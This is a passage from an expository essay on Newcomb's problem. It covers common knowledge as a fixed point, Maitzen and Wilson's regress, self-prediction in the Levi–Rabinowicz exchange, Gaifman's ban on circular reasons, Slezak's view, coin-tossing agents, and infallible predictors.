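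A finite sentence can replace the endless series of levels if it refers to itself. On what the logician Jon Barwise called the fixed-point view, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. In symbols, let F be the set of states in which the fact is true, and let E(X) be the set of states in which everyone knows that the actual state is in X. Then common knowledge of the fact is the largest set C for which

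C = E(F ∩ C),

where F ∩ C contains the states that are in both F and C.

This is circular, but we can calculate C. We start with all the states and keep only those in which everyone knows that the fact is true and that the actual state is among those kept so far. We repeat this until nothing changes. In the four-state model the rule is true everywhere, so we remove nothing, and C contains all four states.

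The result is different for the agent who has heard the rules but can't tell whether the predictor was listening. The first pass leaves only the world in which the predictor was listening, because in the others the predictor doesn't know that the agent has heard the rules. The second pass removes that world too, because in it the agent thinks the predictor may have been out of the room. So it isn't common knowledge in any of the worlds that the agent has heard the rules.

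Maitzen and Wilson's regress has a similar solution. Let N be the circumstances in which the agent faces the boxes and believes that the predictor has forecast how many he will take in N. Maitzen and Wilson would reject this solution, because they say that "Those circumstances!" doesn't answer their question. Some self-referring sentences are also defective even though they lead to no contradiction. One is the Truth Teller, "This sentence is true", which Gaifman (1999) discusses in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. We can consistently call it true or false, but nothing settles which it is. The forecast in N doesn't have this defect, because the agent's choice settles whether it was right.

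One of Maitzen and Wilson's referees told them that every game involves a circle of this kind. Each player is rational if they maximize their expected payoff on the assumption that the other player is rational. Maitzen and Wilson reply that nobody could learn from this what "rational" means. That is true, but a pair of strategies can still satisfy this condition for both players, and game theorists look for such pairs.

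Another objection is that people seem to understand the idea of a God who foreknows their actions, even though that idea leads to the same regress. Maitzen and Wilson answer that they don't claim to understand omniscient foreknowledge either. But Nozick's predictor isn't omniscient, and most people understand what it means for a friend to guess what they will do.

### When the agent is certain of his choice

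Suppose we add to the model that it is common knowledge that the agent follows EDT and that EDT recommends one-boxing. He is then certain that he will one-box, so the two states in which he two-boxes have probability zero. His a is still 0.99, but the usual ratio doesn't define b, because it is zero divided by zero. He can no longer calculate what two-boxing is worth, although he became certain of one-boxing by making that calculation.

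Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), describes a weaker assumption that avoids this. Under this assumption, everyone believes that everyone else is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on, but nobody has to believe that he himself is rational. The predictor could then be sure that the agent will choose rationally, and the agent could believe that the predictor is sure, without being sure himself.

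An agent who is certain of his choice can also treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from ratios. If we pick a point on the earth's surface at random, the probability that it lies exactly on the equator is zero. But given that it does, a probability of 1/2 that it is in the western hemisphere seems reasonable. In the same way, the agent can believe that the opaque box would probably be empty if he two-boxed, even though he is certain that he won't.

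The drawback is that his other probabilities no longer restrict b. He could set it at 0.01 or 0.99 without contradicting himself, and EDT would recommend one-boxing in the first case but two-boxing in the second. He has to set b using the track record or what he knows about the predictor's method.

Another remedy is to allow a small chance of error. Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that he will one-box, and thinks that otherwise his hand will slip and he will take both. Then b has a value, but it depends on whether the predictor foresees slips. A predictor that has studied only how he deliberates will usually forecast one-boxing even when he is going to slip. Let s be the share of slips that it foresees as well as it foresees deliberate choices, and suppose that in the rest it fills the box 99 percent of the time. Then b = 0.01s + 0.99(1 − s), and

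a − b = 0.98s.

At Nozick's stakes, EDT recommends one-boxing if s is above about 0.001. If the predictor can't foresee slips at all, a equals b, and EDT recommends two-boxing to an agent who is nearly certain that he will one-box. This is odd, because how the predictor treats people whose hands slip is poor evidence of how it treats people who take both boxes on purpose. The remedy works best if the small chance of two-boxing is the chance that the agent will change his mind, since the predictor could foresee that.

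### Levi and Rabinowicz on self-prediction

These difficulties wouldn't arise if a deliberating agent assigned no probabilities to his options. Levi (2007) defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* with an argument about betting. Suppose the agent prefers one-boxing, and somebody offers him a ticket that pays $100 if he one-boxes. He now has to decide both whether to buy the ticket and how many boxes to take. At any price below $100, his best plan is to buy it and one-box. If the highest price he would pay for the ticket measures his probability of one-boxing, that probability is 1.

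Levi also thinks that an act is an option only for someone who regards it as a serious possibility. Two-boxing would then not be an option, and a theory that recommended one-boxing would rule nothing out. Levi says that the agent should not assign these probabilities, because theories of choice would otherwise become empty. He claims only that the probabilities would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, not that it would be contradictory to have them.

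Rabinowicz replies that the ticket doesn't measure how confident the agent is. The agent may be willing to buy the ticket and one-box but unwilling to pay $99 for the ticket alone, because he isn't sure that he would one-box. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that someone who is choosing both things at once can't have this doubt, and that someone who considers the ticket by itself isn't deliberating about the boxes.

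Levi's answer depends on treating the two decisions as one, in which case the price of the ticket reflects what the agent prefers rather than what he expects. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, also says that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that CDT doesn't require agents to predict their own acts. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rebuts many of the main arguments for the ban. In Vavova's summary, Hájek argues that the ban conflicts with mainstream commitments in epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences.

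A more general reason for the ban is that deciding differs from predicting. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer who lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls his thoughts. They tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, so he predicts that he will go, without deciding to. A decision also gives a person a view of his future, but that view rests on his reasons for acting, not on evidence about what is likely. Although this shows that predictions and decisions are different, a person could still have both at once.

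Evidential decision theory (EDT) can still work even if Levi is right. Rabinowicz points out that it needs only the probabilities of the consequences given the acts. The agent could have these without any probabilities for the acts, as long as some complete set of probabilities would be consistent with them. In the four-state model, we could drop the four numbers and keep only a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, which are consistent with any probability of one-boxing between 0 and 1. EDT would still recommend one-boxing, and Maitzen and Wilson's second regress couldn't start, because the agent could have a value for a without a probability of one-boxing.

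Levi also objects that Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's skill as the probability of the choice given the prediction. To get a and b from this, the agent needs probabilities for the predictions, and combining these with the predictor's skill implies a probability for his own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. Like his 1975 complaint, this objection applies only to versions that don't state a and b directly. He accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, which is all that EDT needs here.

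### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Gaifman proposes the broader rule that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act and its results, but not to the fact that he is choosing it, unless he wants to show somebody else what he has chosen.

Gaifman illustrates this with a man called Adam, who can take either one or two boxes, each containing $10. A trustworthy person promises Adam a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, so it seems to earn the bonus. But if Adam takes one box to get the bonus, he is acting rationally and doesn't qualify. The same thing happens if he takes both boxes to get the bonus. Gaifman advises ignoring the promise and taking the $20. An onlooker could say afterward whether Adam had earned the bonus, but Adam can't use the promise to decide what to do.

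Gaifman says that an agent who judges that his choice has no bearing on some event must treat the two as probabilistically independent. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who judged that his choice had no bearing on the contents of the opaque box would have to set a equal to b, however good the predictor's record was. This could make two-boxing the evidential choice without any distrust of the predictor.

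Gaifman doesn't recommend this. He thinks that someone who has seen one-boxers get rich again and again could no longer say that her choice has no bearing on what she will find, and he predicts that he and many people he knows would soon switch to one-boxing. He also thinks that the predictor makes the story needlessly circular, since a long series of games would be persuasive without any explanation.

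What the rule requires therefore depends on what "bearing" means. If it means causal influence, the agent has to ignore the record, which a follower of EDT has no reason to do. If good evidence is enough, the rule permits him to one-box.

Gaifman also uses the rule against a common argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who reasons that her twin thinks as she does, and so will cooperate if she does, is treating her own choosing as a reason. Gaifman adds that similarity alone doesn't make two choices match, just as two identical coins land independently when tossed in separate rooms. He identifies 2r − 1 with the correlation between the players' choices, and says that establishing a correlation of even 0.001 would take very strong evidence.

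This challenges Lewis's claim that a very imperfect replica would be a good enough predictor. But the coins are independent only for someone who knows how they are weighted. If they share an unknown bias, heads on one makes heads on the other more likely, as with two draws from Jeffrey's urn. Similarly, if a player doesn't know which way people like her tend to choose, her own choice is evidence about her twin's.

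### Slezak's cognitive illusion

Slezak thinks that Maitzen and Wilson have noticed a real problem but misdescribed it. In his view, the regress results from a circularity that people can understand, and the Liar paradox is puzzling because it does have a meaning. He reduces Newcomb's problem to two statements. The agent chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever the agent chooses. Together they imply that the agent chooses the opposite of what he chooses.

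Slezak concludes that neither choice is right. He thinks the predictor disguises a game that the agent plays against himself, and that the problem is a cognitive illusion. Like Jeffrey, he compares it to M. C. Escher's staircase, which seems to go up forever but leads back to where it began.

However, Slezak's first statement isn't part of Newcomb's problem. An agent who one-boxes after a forecast of one-boxing, or two-boxes after a forecast of two-boxing, hasn't done the opposite of what the predictor predicted. In the four-state model, the agent does one of these things 99 percent of the time.

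Slezak's statements fit the way some people deliberate. A person who leans toward one-boxing may infer that the box is full and want to take both. He may then infer that it is empty and wish he were a one-boxer. But a person can change his mind repeatedly without being in an impossible situation.

He also proposes a way to set up the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before people are aware of deciding to act, so a computer could fill the opaque box or leave it empty during that interval. The studies by Benjamin Libet that he relies on were about when people moved, so this activity might not show how many boxes they were about to take. But if the apparatus predicted choices slightly better than chance, people could face Newcomb's problem with real money, which would be impossible if the problem were contradictory.

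### Whether an ideally rational agent could face the problem

In a 2018 volume that Gallow reviews, Bermúdez argues that people in realistic cases can, before they choose, learn enough to make a equal to b. He doesn't deny that they face choices that look like Newcomb's problem. Gallow's examples are a voter who treats her decision to vote as evidence that people like her are voting, and a Calvinist who treats resisting temptation as evidence that God has already chosen him for heaven.

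The argument may seem even more persuasive for an ideally rational agent, who overlooks no evidence and draws every inference correctly. If the argument worked, such an agent would always have a = b and could never face a problem in which EDT and CDT disagree.

But being rational doesn't give an agent information he has no way of getting. The agent in the four-state model can know the rules, their logical consequences and all his own probabilities, and a − b is still 0.98 if he doesn't know what the predictor saw in a scan of his brain. Perfect self-knowledge might remove the difference, as the tickle defence assumes, but an agent can reason perfectly without it. If his rationality makes him certain what he will do, the usual ratio doesn't define the probability of the million given the other act, but that doesn't make a equal to b.

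### Agents who toss a coin

The four-state model leaves out agents who let a coin decide. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will use a coin. Gaifman would say that such an agent has already chosen by deciding to toss the coin, and then only carries out that choice. The agent can therefore give heads a probability without predicting his own choice.

A person may not need a coin to randomize his choice. Gaifman describes a lottery that a person can run in his head. The person thinks of two different numbers up to 100, divides one by the other, adds the first two decimal digits of the result, and answers yes if the sum is divisible by 3. Nozick's rule also has to cover methods like this.

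Randomizing can help against a hostile predictor. Gallow describes an evil genius who has poisoned one of two vials and is 60 percent reliable at choosing the one the agent will drink. The genius can't foresee a coin toss, so tossing a coin lowers the agent's risk of drinking the poison from 60 to 50 percent. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer wants the predictor to foresee his choice, so he doesn't have this reason to toss a coin.

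However, without Nozick's rule he could have a different reason. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent reliable at foreseeing the agent's plan, and fills the box whenever it expects him to be more likely to one-box than two-box. He could then use a device that makes him one-box 51 percent of the time. The box would be full with probability 0.99, and he would collect the extra $1,000 in 49 percent of cases.

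| Plan | Worth without the penalty | Worth with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| One-box 51% of the time | $990,490 | $10,490 |

A device that made him one-box 50.1 percent of the time would be better still, and no device would be best, because he could always move a little closer to 50 percent. Nozick's penalty solves this problem by making any randomizing worth less than plain two-boxing if the predictor foresees it this reliably.

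The predictor could achieve much the same by making its probability of filling the box equal to the probability that the agent's device one-boxes, as Hoang's predictor does. If the predictor knew the device exactly, an agent whose device one-boxes 51 percent of the time would expect to get $510,490, far less than by one-boxing for certain.

### A predictor that can't be wrong

According to thiagovscoelho, some writers use "limit case" for the case where the predictor is perfect, so that a is 1 and b is 0. A perfect predictor makes little difference under EDT, since one-boxing's advantage only increases from $979,000 at a reliability of 0.99 to $999,000.

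Infallibility makes a much greater difference to the dominance argument. With a fallible predictor, the agent can compare the two payoffs in each column of Nozick's table. If the predictor can't be wrong, only one payoff in each column is possible, $1,000,000 for one-boxing in one column and $1,000 for two-boxing in the other. In 1969 Nozick therefore favored one-boxing when the predictor can't be wrong, though he favored two-boxing when it is almost certain to be right. Causal decision theorists such as Sobel recommend two-boxing in both cases.

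Nozick's position awkwardly implies that the right choice changes somewhere between a reliability of 0.999999 and certainty, though the agent's expectations hardly change. He could defend it by distinguishing an error that has probability zero from one that is impossible. Levi makes a similar distinction. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the share of heads will approach one half with probability 1, but it is logically possible that it won't. If the predictor's errors merely have probability zero, all four payoffs remain possible and the dominance argument still applies, whereas if errors are impossible, so are two of the payoffs.

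Wolpert and Benford note that Nozick's problem requires only a highly accurate predictor, so an objection to infallible predictors doesn't affect his version. Maitzen and Wilson's argument doesn't depend on infallibility, though they mention that Don Hubin and Glenn Ross think it causes a special problem.

An infallible predictor can make the setup impossible if the agent sees into the opaque box before he chooses. Suppose he would take both boxes if he saw the million, and only the opaque box if he saw that it was empty. The predictor would be wrong in both cases, so no state of the world fits the description. This agent does choose the opposite of the prediction, as in Slezak's first statement. If he would instead take both boxes whatever he saw, the description would be consistent, but the opaque box would have to be empty.
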